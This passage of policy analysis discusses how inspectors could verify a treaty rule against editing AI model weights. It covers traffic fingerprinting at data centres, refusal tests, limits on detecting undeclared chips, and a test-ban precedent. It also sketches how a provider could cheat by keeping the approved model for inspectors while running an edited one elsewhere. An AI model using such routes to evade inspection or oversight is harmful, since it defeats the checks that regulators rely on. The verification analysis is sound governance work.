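To cheat, a provider would have to defeat several checks at once. It could keep the approved model for inspectors and run the edited one on other machines in the same building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes catching this with devices that hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The provider must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Inspectors could verify the rule for large providers once hardware can withstand tampering by its owner, except on computers that the provider never declared, which the method does not cover. Until then, they could rely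 on refusal tests, physical inspections and whistleblowers, which give weaker assurance but are available now.

Governments can promise to forbid private individuals from making the edit, but nobody can confirm that those individuals obey. Nor can anyone confirm that a government agency isn't running an edited model on a few undeclared chips, which matters more in a treaty between rivals. The rule could still have some effect. If police seized a person's computer for another reason, the fingerprint would show that the weights had changed, and a refusal test would show what the change had done. If the person uploaded the model, a platform could remove it.

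Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Drafters could follow this precedent by limiting the international duty to large providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell access, and leaving private edits to national law. If they kept a universal ban instead, they would need to state which parts inspectors can verify, so that governments do not mistake a lack of reported violations for compliance.
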